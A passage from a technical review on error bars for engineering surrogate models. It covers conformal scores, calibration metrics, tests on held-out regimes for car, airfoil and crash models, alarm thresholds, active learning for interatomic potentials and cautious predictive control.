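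Readings from one stretching test form a smooth curve, so they are not exchangeable with readings from another test. Bahmani therefore treats each curve as a single case and uses its largest score. In a comparison on artificial data, this gave larger corrections than treating every reading as a separate case. Using whole curves also leaves fewer cases. With eight calibration curves, as in one of Bahmani's tests, a finite interval can guarantee a coverage of at most 8/9, or 89%.

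To test extrapolation, Bahmani generated data from a published model of the human artery wall, varying three of its coefficients at random. The test curves extended beyond the strain range of the training and calibration curves. The predictions followed the true response well beyond that range, but at very large strains the intervals became narrower than the actual scatter.

The correction could not prevent this because it is a fixed amount of stress, calibrated at smaller strains, while the scatter grows steeply as the tissue stiffens. For one of the two stress components, the correction was negligible compared with the stress, so the learned limits determined almost the entire interval width. Bahmani adds that the method mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty and that model-form error may also have contributed, and recommends collecting data at large strains and retraining.

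A test on pig heart valves gave a better result. Bahmani trained and calibrated the model on four ratios of stretch between two directions and tested it on a fifth, where the intervals contained most of the measurements. This is encouraging evidence for the physical constraints, but a new ratio is a smaller departure from the training data than a much larger strain would be.

### Scores based on equation residuals

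Equation residuals, which engineers also use to check a surrogate's output directly, can set the width of a conformal interval. Chin (2026), in *Breaking the Translation Equivariance Barrier*, uses the score

$$\frac{|y-\hat y(x)|}{1+\lambda\,|R(x)|}$$

where R(x) is the residual at that point and λ determines how strongly it affects the width. The interval is wider where the prediction violates the equation more. For flow through a porous material, with λ set to 1, the coverage was 90.1% against a target of 90%. The average width was only 4% larger than with a constant width, and the widths varied by about 21% around their average.

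The varying width helps only if large residuals coincide with large errors. For a bending beam, residuals and errors were almost unrelated. For two-dimensional heat flow, the correlation was negative, so the intervals tended to be wider where the errors were smaller. A prediction with a wrong boundary condition can have a residual of zero, and this score would give it the narrowest interval.

According to Chin, a 2025 method by Gopakumar and colleagues uses the residual itself as the score. Calibration then needs no measured or simulated solutions, because an exact solution has zero residual. But the method gives a range for the residual, not directly for the temperature or stress that an engineer wants to know.

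Chin also examined a chain of surrogates in which one predicts a temperature field and the next uses it to predict how a structure deforms. The first version of the preprint, from June 2026, included a theorem that bounded the loss of coverage by the distance between the old and new input distributions. In the second version, Chin explains that the theorem was false because the inputs can have the same distribution while their relation to the outcomes is completely different.

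An example shows the error. Suppose a part is at 300 °C in half of all cases and at 400 °C in the other half, but the first surrogate always predicts the wrong temperature. The second surrogate still receives each temperature half the time, so the distance between the input distributions is zero. But it always calculates the expansion for the wrong temperature, so if its intervals are narrow, their coverage is zero.

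The corrected theorem uses the distance between the joint distributions of inputs and outcomes. To relate part of that distance to the first surrogate's error, Chin assumes that a small change in temperature causes only a small change, in total variation, in the distribution of the deformation. This demanding condition fails if the temperature determines the deformation exactly. Two different temperatures then give two different deformations, and the distance between the deformation distributions is 1 however close the temperatures are.

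In the experiments, the intervals for the deformation had a coverage of 84.9% with true temperatures as input, but only 26.7% with the first surrogate's predicted temperatures. In an earlier test, coverage had dropped by less than six points when random errors of the same size were added to the inputs. Real prediction errors are correlated across neighbouring points, so they do not average out as random ones do.

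An engineer can avoid this failure by calibrating the chain as a whole, comparing its final predictions with the true final results. For a boiling model that takes its flow conditions from another code, the calibration errors should likewise come from running the two codes together. The resulting interval would account for errors passed from one code to the other, but its guarantee would still apply only to conditions like those in the calibration data.

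## Testing error bars under conditions the model has not seen

An engineer with an error bar from any of these methods still needs to know whether it would give a warning in time. A random split cannot show this, so the engineer has to leave some conditions out of training and calibration and test the model on them. The test needs several measurements, because error bars can have the right width on average without being wider where the errors are larger.

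### Five measurements

For test case i, let eᵢ be the error of the prediction and σᵢ the standard deviation that the method reports. The coverage of nominal 95% intervals is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big(|e_i| \le 1.96\,\sigma_i\big)$$

where **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. Coverage does not show how far outside their intervals the missed values lie. The root-mean-square error in units of the predicted standard deviation, or z-RMS, takes this into account:

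$$z\text{-RMS} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{e_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2}$$

A z-RMS of 1 means that the bars match the errors overall, and a value of 2 means that the errors are typically twice as large as stated. A good value can hide a serious problem. If one prediction in 100 is off by ten standard deviations and the other 99 are exact, the z-RMS is 1 and the coverage is 99%. Guth, Mojahed and Sapsis (2024), in *Quality measures for the evaluation of machine learning architectures*, therefore plot the whole distribution of e/σ, along with that of the stated uncertainty σ. If the distribution of e/σ is not centred on zero, the model is biased, like the overpredicting boiling model in the DNBR example.

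Rank correlation measures whether wider bars accompany larger errors. The engineer ranks the cases once by σ and once by the size of the error. If dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of case i and there are no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation between two orders is 1 if they are identical, close to 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

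The AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures whether the bars separate unfamiliar cases from familiar ones:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(\sigma_{\text{unfamiliar}} > \sigma_{\text{familiar}})$$

This score is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case has a wider error bar than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

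The growth ratio, which Tangsali and colleagues define in their study of car and aircraft surrogates, compares how much the bars and the errors grow when conditions change:

$$\text{growth ratio} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}/\sigma_{\text{old}}}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{new}}/\text{RMSE}_{\text{old}}}$$

Here σ is the average predicted standard deviation and RMSE is the root-mean-square error. If the errors triple and the error bars only double, the ratio is 0.67.

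### Passing one test and failing another

In a constructed example, a boiling model makes four predictions under familiar conditions and four under unfamiliar ones. Method A gives each prediction its own standard deviation, while method B always gives 7%. All values are percentages of the critical heat flux.

| | Familiar | | | | Unfamiliar | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 10.2 | 12.6 |
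| Method A | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Method B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The measurements under the unfamiliar conditions are:

| Measurement | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 95% intervals | 0% | 100% |
| z-RMS | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Rank correlation with error | 1 | Undefined |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 |
| Growth ratio | 0.36 | 0.25 |

Method A identifies every unfamiliar case and ranks the errors correctly, but none of its intervals contains the true value. Method B's intervals all contain the true value, but they don't indicate which prediction to check.

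Error bars can also have good coverage when the predictions are very poor. *SPARC* (2026), a study of models for discovering materials, fitted a model to catalysts with three cobalt levels and tested it on 56 records with four other levels. The nominal 90% intervals contained all 56 measured values, but the predictions had an R² of −7.7. Their total squared error was almost nine times what it would have been if the model had always predicted the average of the 56 measurements.

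### What rescaling can repair

If the bars are too narrow by a constant factor, an engineer can correct them with held-out data. The multiplier is the z-RMS on those data:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}}, \qquad \sigma_i' = s\,\sigma_i$$

Unlike conformal calibration, this does not guarantee any particular coverage, but it makes the z-RMS on the held-out data exactly 1.

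Rescaling cannot repair a growth ratio below one. The multiplier widens the bars for the old and new conditions by the same factor, so it cancels out of the ratio. It also leaves the rank correlation and the AUROC unchanged. If all the bars within each set of conditions have the same width, the z-RMS is simply RMSE/σ, and after rescaling on the old conditions

$$z\text{-RMS}_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{\text{growth ratio}}$$

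With a growth ratio of 0.5, the errors under the new conditions are typically two stated standard deviations. If they are normally distributed around zero, the 95% intervals contain the true value about 67% of the time. A larger multiplier would correct this, but choosing it requires measurements from the new conditions, and it would make the bars too wide under the old ones.

### New car bodies

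Tangsali and colleagues used these measurements to compare error bars for three engineering problems. They all work for NVIDIA and built the methods in PhysicsNeMo, the company's software framework, so NVIDIA has an interest in the results, although many are unfavourable.

The first problem was airflow around cars. The surrogate predicts the pressure and three components of friction at every point on a car's surface. It was trained on 3,252 fastbacks, with 100 more used for rescaling, and tested on another 100 fastbacks, 100 notchbacks and 100 estatebacks. Notchbacks have a rear shape fairly close to a fastback's, while estatebacks have a much blunter one.

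They compared a Gaussian process on learned features, dropout with 20 passes and an ensemble of five networks. The Gaussian process also learned the typical size of the surrogate's remaining errors and included it in the bar. The other two methods reported only the disagreement between predictions, which put them at a disadvantage before rescaling. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals at individual points:

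| Method | Rescaled? | Fastback | Notchback | Estateback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | No | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.5% |
| Gaussian process | Yes | 94.9% | 92.7% | 91.1% |
| Dropout | No | 51.1% | 48.8% | 48.2% |
| Dropout | Yes | 94.8% | 93.3% | 92.9% |
| Ensemble | No | 68.1% | 66.2% | 66.6% |
| Ensemble | Yes | 95.4% | 94.7% | 94.7% |

The rescaling multipliers were 1.2 to 1.4 for the Gaussian process, 2.6 to 3.4 for the ensemble and 3.6 to 5.0 for dropout. Without rescaling, the Gaussian process was clearly the best, but its advantage came mainly from the learned error size. The part of its error bar that depends on distance from the training data had a standard deviation only about a tenth of the total. After rescaling, the ensemble's coverage held up best on the new body styles.

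Detecting the new styles was harder:

| Method | AUROC, notchback | AUROC, estateback | Growth of pressure error, estateback | Growth of pressure bar, estateback | Growth ratio, estateback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.514 | 0.719 | 1.24 | 1.04 | 0.84 |
| Dropout | 0.451 | 0.650 | 1.18 | 1.03 | 0.87 |
| Ensemble | 0.562 | 0.883 | 1.35 | 1.11 | 0.82 |

None of the methods could reliably distinguish notchbacks from fastbacks. This did little harm, because the pressure errors were only 4 to 5% larger on notchbacks than on fastbacks. An AUROC near 0.5 is a serious problem only if the unfamiliar cases also have much larger errors.

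For estatebacks, the ensemble was the best at detection but had the lowest growth ratio, because its pressure errors grew by 35% while its error bars for pressure grew by only 11%. Its coverage stayed near 95%, probably because that figure averages the pressure with the three friction components, whose errors grew much less. An engineer who needed only the pressure could not rely on the overall coverage.

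All three methods gave useful information about where on a car the errors were. The rank correlation between the width of the error bar and the size of the error at individual points ranged from 0.55 to 0.73. On the estateback that Tangsali and colleagues mapped, the bars and the errors were both large around the rear edge of the roof and the adjacent pillars.

### Airfoils at steeper angles

The second problem was a more direct test of extrapolation. The surrogate predicts the flow around an airfoil, the cross-section of a wing, at different angles to the oncoming air. The training angles ran from about −2.5 to 12.5 degrees, and 196 test cases lay up to 2.5 degrees beyond either end, about a sixth of the training range. Tangsali and colleagues tested only the Gaussian process and dropout, and rescaled both using 159 cases from inside that range.

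| Measurement | Gaussian process | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Relative error, inside range | 8.5% | 18.1% |
| Relative error, outside range | 15.0% | 19.1% |
| z-RMS inside range, before rescaling | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| z-RMS outside range, after rescaling | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Rank correlation with error, outside range | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Growth ratio | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The Gaussian process was better at detecting unfamiliar angles and at ranking errors, but its error bars were much further from the right size. Using only its distance-dependent part for detection would have given an AUROC of 0.91. Dropout's lower z-RMS outside the range is not a clear advantage, because its predictions were already poor inside the range and had less room to get worse. An ordinary network without error bars was the most accurate outside the range, with an error of 9.8%.

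Tangsali and colleagues measured a z-RMS of 4.7, far above the value of about 1.4 expected from a growth ratio of 0.70. This is probably because the growth ratio compares averages over the whole flow, while the z-RMS squares the ratio of error to error bar at every point. A few regions where the error bars are far too narrow can therefore dominate the z-RMS but hardly change the growth ratio.

### Crashes inside the tested range

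The third problem was to predict how a car deforms in a crash. The data came from 150 simulations that varied the thickness of 33 parts at the front of the car by up to 20%. Tangsali and colleagues used 135 for training and eight for rescaling, and tested the surrogate on the other seven, which were inside the range of designs. They compared predictions at 185 points around the driver and passenger.

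| Measurement | Gaussian process | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 59.5 mm | 30.5 mm |
| Coverage before rescaling | 83.1% | 46.4% |
| Coverage after rescaling | 93.3% | 98.1% |
| Error in two rebound runs, relative to the other five | 3.54 | 1.77 |
| Rescaled bar in those runs, relative to the other five | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The overall coverage looks good, but the error bars were no wider in the two runs with the largest errors, in which the structure mainly rebounded. The Gaussian process's errors were about 3.5 times as large in these runs as in the others, yet its bars were the same width, and dropout's bars were narrower. Seven runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that error bars can fail on the hardest cases even when every input is inside the training range.

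### From a pressure map to drag

Engineers often need one number, such as a car's drag, which the software calculates by adding up the pressure and friction forces over the surface. The error bar on the total depends on whether errors at different points tend to have the same sign. If 10,000 patches each contribute an error with standard deviation σ, the total's standard deviation is 100σ when the errors are independent and 10,000σ when they are all the same.

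Tangsali and colleagues first calculated the uncertainty in drag as if the errors at different points on the surface were independent. They then calculated the drag separately for each network in the ensemble and took the spread, which was 15 to 22 times as large as the first estimate. For dropout, the same change made a difference of only about 10%, which suggests its random variations largely cancel out across the surface. They could not do the second calculation for the Gaussian process because their software gave its uncertainty only point by point.

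Even the more careful calculation did not reliably identify the cars with the largest drag errors. If a surrogate overestimates the drag of every car by a similar amount, no ranking of the cars can reveal this shared error.

### Choosing cases for the solver

An engineer who can afford only a few full simulations could run them for the cars with the widest bars. To test this, Tangsali and colleagues ranked the cars by their average pressure uncertainty, removed the most uncertain first, and tracked the error of the rest. They compared the resulting curve with the one from a perfect ranking. The area between the two curves is zero if the rankings work equally well:

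| Method | Fastback | Notchback | Estateback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.037 |
| Dropout | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.025 |
| Ensemble | 0.030 | 0.022 | 0.023 |

The Gaussian process scored best on the familiar style and worst on estatebacks, although several differences are within the margin of error. Tangsali and colleagues describe the benefit of choosing cases this way as modest. A method that chooses well among familiar designs may therefore not be the best for new ones.

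### Holding out whole regimes

These results suggest that engineers should hold out whole regimes when they test error bars. For a boiling model, an engineer could leave out all the data from wide tubes, train and calibrate the model on the rest, and then measure the coverage and growth ratio in the wide tubes. Repeating this for the highest pressures and the lowest flows would show which changes the bars respond to. Tangsali and colleagues recommend separate data sets for choosing the model, calibrating it, testing it in the old conditions, and testing it under the changes expected in use.

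Materials researchers often measure many small variations of a few successful materials, so splitting the data at random puts near-copies of the training examples in the test set. *Citrine Informatics* (2026), which describes a platform for developing materials, recommends leaving one cluster of similar materials out of training at a time. *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses 1,375 tests on unfamiliar materials and scores both the predictions and their uncertainties.

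The broadest engineering comparison comes from Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. They tested 12 methods on seven public data sets, first with a random split, then with new cases concentrated towards one end of the range, and finally with a whole regime held out. The held-out regimes included concrete older than any in the training data, a power plant's hottest hours and an air-quality sensor's first winter. The table gives the average coverage of nominal 95% intervals for five of the methods, with the width as a share of the full range of outcomes:

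| Method | Random split | Partial shift | Regime held out | Width, regime held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 56% |
| Dropout | 96% | 93% | 65% | 31% |
| Ensemble of five | 96% | 91% | 60% | 41% |
| Conformal, constant width | 96% | 89% | 48% | 22% |
| Conformal, scaled by a Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 67% |

On a random split, these methods looked almost equally good. When the test data came from a held-out regime, the two that depend on a Gaussian process had the highest coverage, partly because their intervals were very wide. On data from a ship's gas turbine, one Gaussian process covered every outcome, but its intervals were twice as wide as the full range of outcomes and would be useless to an engineer.

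Lawal and colleagues also found that tuning a method on the old conditions did not reliably improve it under new ones. Improvements on validation data had a rank correlation of 0.33 with improvements on a random test set, but only 0.04 with improvements in a held-out regime. Using validation data to choose a different kernel for the Gaussian process raised its coverage from 8% to 48% on data about heating buildings but lowered it from 100% to 80% on the turbine data.

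The choice of calibration data also affects coverage. For aircraft engines, Lawal and colleagues compared calibrating on whole engines with calibrating on randomly chosen readings, where the training and calibration sets shared engines. Choosing readings at random lowered coverage on new engines by up to six percentage points, and by up to 12 in the worst-covered group, even when conditions did not change. An engineer using the public boiling data could likewise keep all the data from each experiment in one set.

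A milder shift can have a much smaller effect. In *A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates*, Vakhshouri (2026) tested a surrogate model that predicts the stability of the plasma edge in fusion devices, and set the success criteria before seeing any results. When the plasma's cross-section was more triangular than in the training data, the coverage of the model's 90% intervals fell from 90.1% to 85.3%.

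Ensemble spread was a poor indicator of the new shape (AUROC 0.63) but a much better indicator of whether a prediction's interval missed the true value (AUROC 0.86). Engineers usually care more about the second task, because an unfamiliar case with a small error needs no warning.

Vakhshouri also corrected an earlier conference abstract, which had reported a rank correlation of 0.69 between the ensemble's spread and its error. One network had not finished training when that test was run. With all the networks trained, the correlation was about zero for familiar cases.

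### Why data alone cannot guarantee coverage

Haußmann and colleagues conclude that no method gives reliable coverage in extrapolation without further assumptions. In the pendulum example, different laws can fit the same small swings but predict very different accelerations at 90 degrees. A method that uses only those measurements gives the same interval whichever law is true. With no limit on the possible laws, the true value could be almost anything, so a finite interval can be justified only by an assumption about which laws are plausible.

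Coverage does not always fail outside the training data. Haußmann and colleagues accept that some methods, such as Gaussian processes with carefully chosen kernels, can do better in mild extrapolation. The rescaled ensemble had almost the right coverage on estatebacks, but Tangsali and colleagues could show this only because they had simulations of estatebacks to compare with the predictions.

### The case for bars of the wrong size

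Error bars can be useful even if their size is wrong, as long as predictions with larger errors tend to have wider bars. An engineer deciding which of 100 designs to simulate first needs only that ranking. In the tests where Lawal and colleagues held out a regime, the ensemble's coverage was only 60%, but the median rank correlation between interval width and error size was 0.65. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* reports a similar pattern for plasma drift. The gap between stated and actual coverage rose from 0.031 on the training machine to 0.089 in the most unfamiliar conditions on another machine, but the prediction error still increased steadily with the ensemble's spread.

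The order can also take less computation to estimate than the size. Guth and colleagues cite earlier work in which two networks were enough to choose the next experiment, but they needed up to eight to better estimate the size of the uncertainty. A few measurements from the new regime can correct the size later, but rescaling the uncertainties by a common factor cannot correct a wrong order. In the plasma-edge study, conformal calibration on 30 cases with the new shape brought average coverage back to 90.3%, although coverage was 82% or lower in the worst 5% of random selections.

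However, a correct order does not show whether the unchecked predictions are accurate enough. In the constructed example, an engineer could use method A to identify the two worst unfamiliar predictions and replace them with simulations. The other two would still be off by 6% and 8%, with stated standard deviations of only about 3%, so a DNBR limit based on those standard deviations would be too low.

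## Acting on a warning

A wider error bar helps only if someone acts on it, so engineers have to decide in advance how wide is too wide and what to do when that limit is exceeded. The usual procedure starts by checking the input against the verified regime. If the input passes, the model makes its prediction and the software compares the error bar with the limit. The engineer can then accept the prediction as it is, accept it with a larger safety margin, use the fallback, or stop.

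A designer comparing fuel layouts can wait a day for a simulation, but a controller that acts every 20 milliseconds needs a safe action ready. The fallback also has to be better than the model under the conditions that triggered the warning. For rod bundles, the older lookup table was usually less accurate than the learned models that an input check would have flagged.

### How wide is too wide

The safety margin gives one threshold. Suppose the errors of a boiling model follow a normal distribution around zero, with a standard deviation s relative to the prediction. The actual heat flux stays below the true limit with 95% probability if

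$$s \le \frac{1-1/\text{DNBR}}{1.645}$$

| DNBR at this location | Largest acceptable standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 1.11 | 6% |
| 1.2 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 20% |
| 2.0 | 30% |

A standard deviation of 12% is therefore acceptable where the ratio is 1.5 but not where it is 1.2. In the second case, the engineer could keep the prediction and lower the heat flux by about 4%, which would raise the ratio to the required 1.25. This assumes the error bar has the right width. If tests on held-out regimes show errors twice as large as stated, the engineer should halve the thresholds.

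Where a bad prediction wastes money and does not endanger anyone, the threshold can follow from costs. Let F be the cost of calling the fallback, M the cost of accepting a bad prediction, and P the probability that a prediction with this error bar is bad. Calling the fallback pays if

$$P > \frac{F}{M}$$

If a simulation takes one hour and a bad prediction wastes 50 hours of design work, running the simulation saves time on average when the probability P of a bad prediction is above 2%. To estimate P, the engineer needs past cases with both a prediction and a trusted result.

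### Counting the alarms

Suppose 1% of 10,000 queries lie outside the verified regime. An alarm catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Outside the regime | Inside the regime | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| No alarm | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |

Only 14% of the alarms are true, because queries inside the regime outnumber those outside it by 99 to 1. If a new product line moved 20% of the queries outside the regime, the same system would raise 1,600 true alarms and 400 false ones. The share of true alarms would rise to 80%, but the number of misses would also rise, from 20 to 400.

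Suppose 100 of 10,000 queries fall outside the verified regime. A lower threshold might catch 95% of them and wrongly flag 15% of the others, giving 95 true alarms, 1,485 false ones and 5 misses. Compared with the higher threshold, it avoids 15 misses but raises 1,005 more alarms, or 67 for each miss avoided. If every miss is a bad prediction, and one bad prediction is as undesirable as 50 fallback calls, the lower threshold is not worth using.

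When six out of seven alarms are false, people who have to review every one start to dismiss them without looking, or raise the threshold until the alarms stop. ISA-18.2, an alarm-management standard for the process industries, treats an average of about six alarms an hour as acceptable for one operator. The best remedy is to run the fallback automatically, so that the 575 alarms use computer time instead of people's attention. Another is a second, independent check. If it confirms 90% of the true alarms and clears 80% of the false ones, 72 true and 99 false alarms remain. The share of true alarms rises to 42%, but the check adds eight misses.

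The original 20 misses are harder to deal with because their error bars look normal. An engineer could send a random sample of accepted predictions to the fallback, but a sample of 500 would contain about one miss on average and would have a one-in-three chance of containing none. Even if the sample contained none, the engineer could not rule out, at 95% confidence, that there were 50 misses among the 9,425 accepted predictions. Random checks can therefore reveal a widespread problem but not a rare one. To protect against a single miss, the engineer needs something that does not share the model's errors, such as a conservation law, a temperature sensor that shuts the equipment down, or a margin that already allows for some bad predictions.

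The alarm can also fail. NVIDIA warns that if the program does not keep dropout active at prediction time, dropout returns a standard deviation of exactly zero everywhere, without an error message. The alarm would then never go off, whatever the threshold. Running a few inputs from well outside the regime after every software update is a useful check that the alarm still works.

### Setting a budget for the remaining error

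Ryu, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled DFT Selection for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, derive the threshold from the amount of error a user will tolerate. Their fallback is density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical calculation of energies and forces. A small network scores each arrangement of atoms by how wrong the learned potential is likely to be, and arrangements that score above a threshold λ go to DFT. To choose λ, they use n calibration molecules with known errors and take the highest value that satisfies

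$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le \varepsilon$$

Here Lᵢ is the total error in the accepted predictions for molecule i, B is a cap on that error, and ε is the budget per molecule. The extra B allows for the new molecule, whose error is unknown. With 99 calibration molecules, a cap of 10 and a budget of 0.5, the accepted predictions may have a total error of at most 40 across the calibration set. With only 15 molecules, the B term alone is 0.625, which exceeds the budget, so everything goes to DFT.

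When the remaining error was limited to 30% of the original, this method sent 58% of the arrangements to DFT on average. Random selection sent 72%, disagreement between three learned potentials sent 62%, and a perfect ranking would have sent 54%. The savings are modest because even a perfect ranking cannot avoid many DFT calculations when the errors are spread fairly evenly, as they were in one of the three data sets. On that data set, disagreement achieved only 14 to 27% of the possible saving over random selection, while the trained score achieved 82 to 89%. The three potentials had learned from a different kind of DFT calculation than the user's, so they shared an error that their disagreement could not reveal. Where the two kinds of calculation matched closely, a trained combination of the disagreement signals did slightly better than the score.

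Using the fallback for only some cases can also make comparisons between them worse. On the same data set, replacing only some of the learned potential's predictions with DFT energies made each molecule's lowest-energy shape harder to identify. The potential's errors for different shapes of one molecule tend to have the same sign, so they cancel when two shapes are compared, but not if only one of them has a DFT energy. The same problem could arise if a car designer ran the full simulation for only one of two similar bodies.

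As with other conformal methods, the guarantee holds only on average and only for molecules from the same population as the calibration set.

### Learning on the fly in atomic simulation

A molecular dynamics simulation moves atoms in tiny time steps and needs the forces on them at each step. Quantum calculations give accurate forces but are usually too slow for more than a few hundred atoms. A learned potential is fast, but the simulation can drift into arrangements unlike any in the potential's training data. Learning on the fly means running a quantum calculation when this happens and retraining the potential with the result.

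Podryabinkin and Shapeev (2016), in *Active Learning of Linearly Parametrized Interatomic Potentials*, decide when to do this with an extrapolation grade γ:

$$c = b(x)\,A^{-1}, \qquad \gamma(x) = \max_j |c_j|$$

The row b(x) lists the potential's m terms for the new arrangement x. The matrix A has one such row for each of m training arrangements. These arrangements are chosen to make the determinant of A as large as possible, which favours arrangements that differ strongly from one another. If the potential fits those m energies exactly, its prediction for x is the sum of those energies weighted by c. A grade above 1 counts as extrapolation.

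Suppose a boiling formula has only a constant and a pressure term, and the two selected tests were at 4 and 12 megapascals. At 8 megapascals, both weights are 0.5, so the grade is 0.5. At 20 megapascals the weights are −1 and 2, and at 84 they are −9 and 10, so an error in the measurement at 12 megapascals is multiplied by ten in the prediction at 84. Like leverage, the grade depends only on the inputs and the terms in the formula, and it does not include model-form error.

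At each time step, the software then follows this rule:

1. Calculate the grade of the current arrangement.
2. If it does not exceed the threshold, use the potential's forces.
3. Otherwise, run the quantum calculation, add the result to the training set and refit the potential.
4. Continue with the forces from the refitted potential.

Podryabinkin and Shapeev tested several thresholds on 128 lithium atoms at 300 K:

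| Threshold | Quantum calculations | Typical force error (eV/Å) | Largest force error (eV/Å) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,712 | 0.015 | 0.13 |
| 1.1 | 1,958 | 0.016 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 873 | 0.016 | 0.13 |
| 11 | 397 | 0.016 | 0.31 |

The typical error hardly changed, but at a threshold of 11 the largest error more than doubled. For 95% of arrangements, the force error was between 0.04 and 0.22 times the grade. The grade is therefore a rough estimate of the error, good enough to decide when to call the fallback but too imprecise to set a safety margin.

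Another test compared the rule with a fixed schedule at lithium's melting temperature. Without further learning, the simulation broke down about every 15 picoseconds, with atoms far too close together. Adding a quantum calculation every 100 steps extended this to 150 picoseconds but required 1,500 calculations. With the grade-based rule, the simulation ran for 0.5 microseconds without a failure and needed only about 50 calculations.

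Refitting the potential during a run changes the forces, which can violate conservation of energy. *The MLIP package* (Novikov, Gubaev and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses two thresholds. Above a grade of about 2, the software saves the arrangement for later training and continues the run. Above about 10, it stops, runs the quantum calculations, retrains the potential and restarts the simulation from the beginning. *Accelerating global search of adsorbate molecule position using machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2024) uses similar thresholds of 2.1 and 10.

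In an aluminium example, Novikov and colleagues started with ten training arrangements and set the thresholds to 3 and 10. The first run completed one time step, the second completed four, and the 58th completed all 10,000, after the software had added 225 arrangements. Over the same period, the force error on a separate test set fell only from 13.5% to 12%. The average error showed almost no improvement, although the potential had gone from useless to reliable for this simulation.

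Other programs apply the same idea to different error estimates. VASP, a widely used quantum simulation package, uses a Bayesian estimate of the force error. According to *Dynamically training machine-learning-based force fields for strongly anharmonic materials* (2026), VASP's original rule retrained the potential whenever this estimate exceeded the average of the values recorded just after earlier retraining. The threshold therefore fell as the potential improved, and the software collected many nearly identical arrangements. In *Direct Simulation of LiNi0.8Mn0.1Co0.1O2 Transport Properties* (2026), a study of a battery material, an arrangement went to DFT only if four networks' predictions of a force differed by between 0.05 and 0.50 eV/Å. The upper limit probably excludes arrangements too distorted to be worth learning.

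Researchers routinely use these methods. *Origins of Pressure-Enhanced Thermal Transport in Organic Semiconductors* (2026), for example, used VASP's scheme with its default error threshold. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) reviewed more than seventy studies and found that active learning often cuts the number of quantum calculations tenfold. In one case, a Gaussian process needed only 39 quantum calculations to learn silver iodide well enough to reproduce the jump in its conductivity near 420 K.

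Random selection has beaten uncertainty-based selection at least once. In a study of 112 materials, potentials with very small test errors still got rare events qualitatively wrong in about 9% of the materials, in one case predicting a stable state that does not exist. A simulation that settles into a false state gives plausible results, so the error may go unnoticed.

### Controllers that keep further from the limits

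A model predictive controller forecasts how a system will respond over the next few moments, picks the best sequence of actions, carries out the first and then repeats the calculation. Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, combine a simple physical model with a Gaussian process that learns what the model leaves out. They require the system to stay within its limits with a chosen probability p. For a single upper limit, this becomes

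$$\mu + \alpha\,\sigma \le \text{limit}$$

where μ is the predicted value and σ its standard deviation. *Zero-Order Optimization for Gaussian Process-based Model Predictive Control* (2022) gives two choices for α. If the errors are normally distributed, α is 1.645 for a probability of 95%. For errors of any distribution it is

$$\alpha=\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

or about 4.36. With a temperature limit of 600 °C, the controller may then aim no higher than:

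| Standard deviation of the forecast | Normal errors | Any distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 592 °C | 578 °C |
| 20 °C | 567 °C | 513 °C |

The controller has no separate alarm. It gives up performance gradually as the forecast becomes less certain, and gets it back as data accumulate.

The hard part is carrying the uncertainty forward through the forecast, because a modelling error that recurs at every step, such as a drag estimate for a car that is always too low, adds up. Hewing and colleagues use approximations that run in real time but give up strict guarantees. They also include future corrections in the forecast. Without these, the predicted uncertainty can grow so quickly that the controller becomes overly conservative.

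They tested the controller on remote-controlled race cars, with a new decision every 20 milliseconds, and report that it was faster and safer than one using the simple model alone. Most other work is at a similar or earlier stage. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) reports collecting data without any safety violation on a mathematical test problem and a three-tank process, but the method has not yet been tested on hardware. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes learning-based control as a whole as practical for many real systems. Cautious control with a Gaussian process, however, is still best regarded as research.

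The caution is only as reliable as the error bar. Schoellig and colleagues note that a Bayesian linear model gives overconfident bounds if its list of terms is wrong. If the error bar is very wide, there may be no action that satisfies the limits. Engineers often avoid this problem by penalising violations instead of forbidding them, but *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) points out that the stated probability of staying safe then no longer holds. The alternative is to have another controller ready.

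### Handing over to a simpler function

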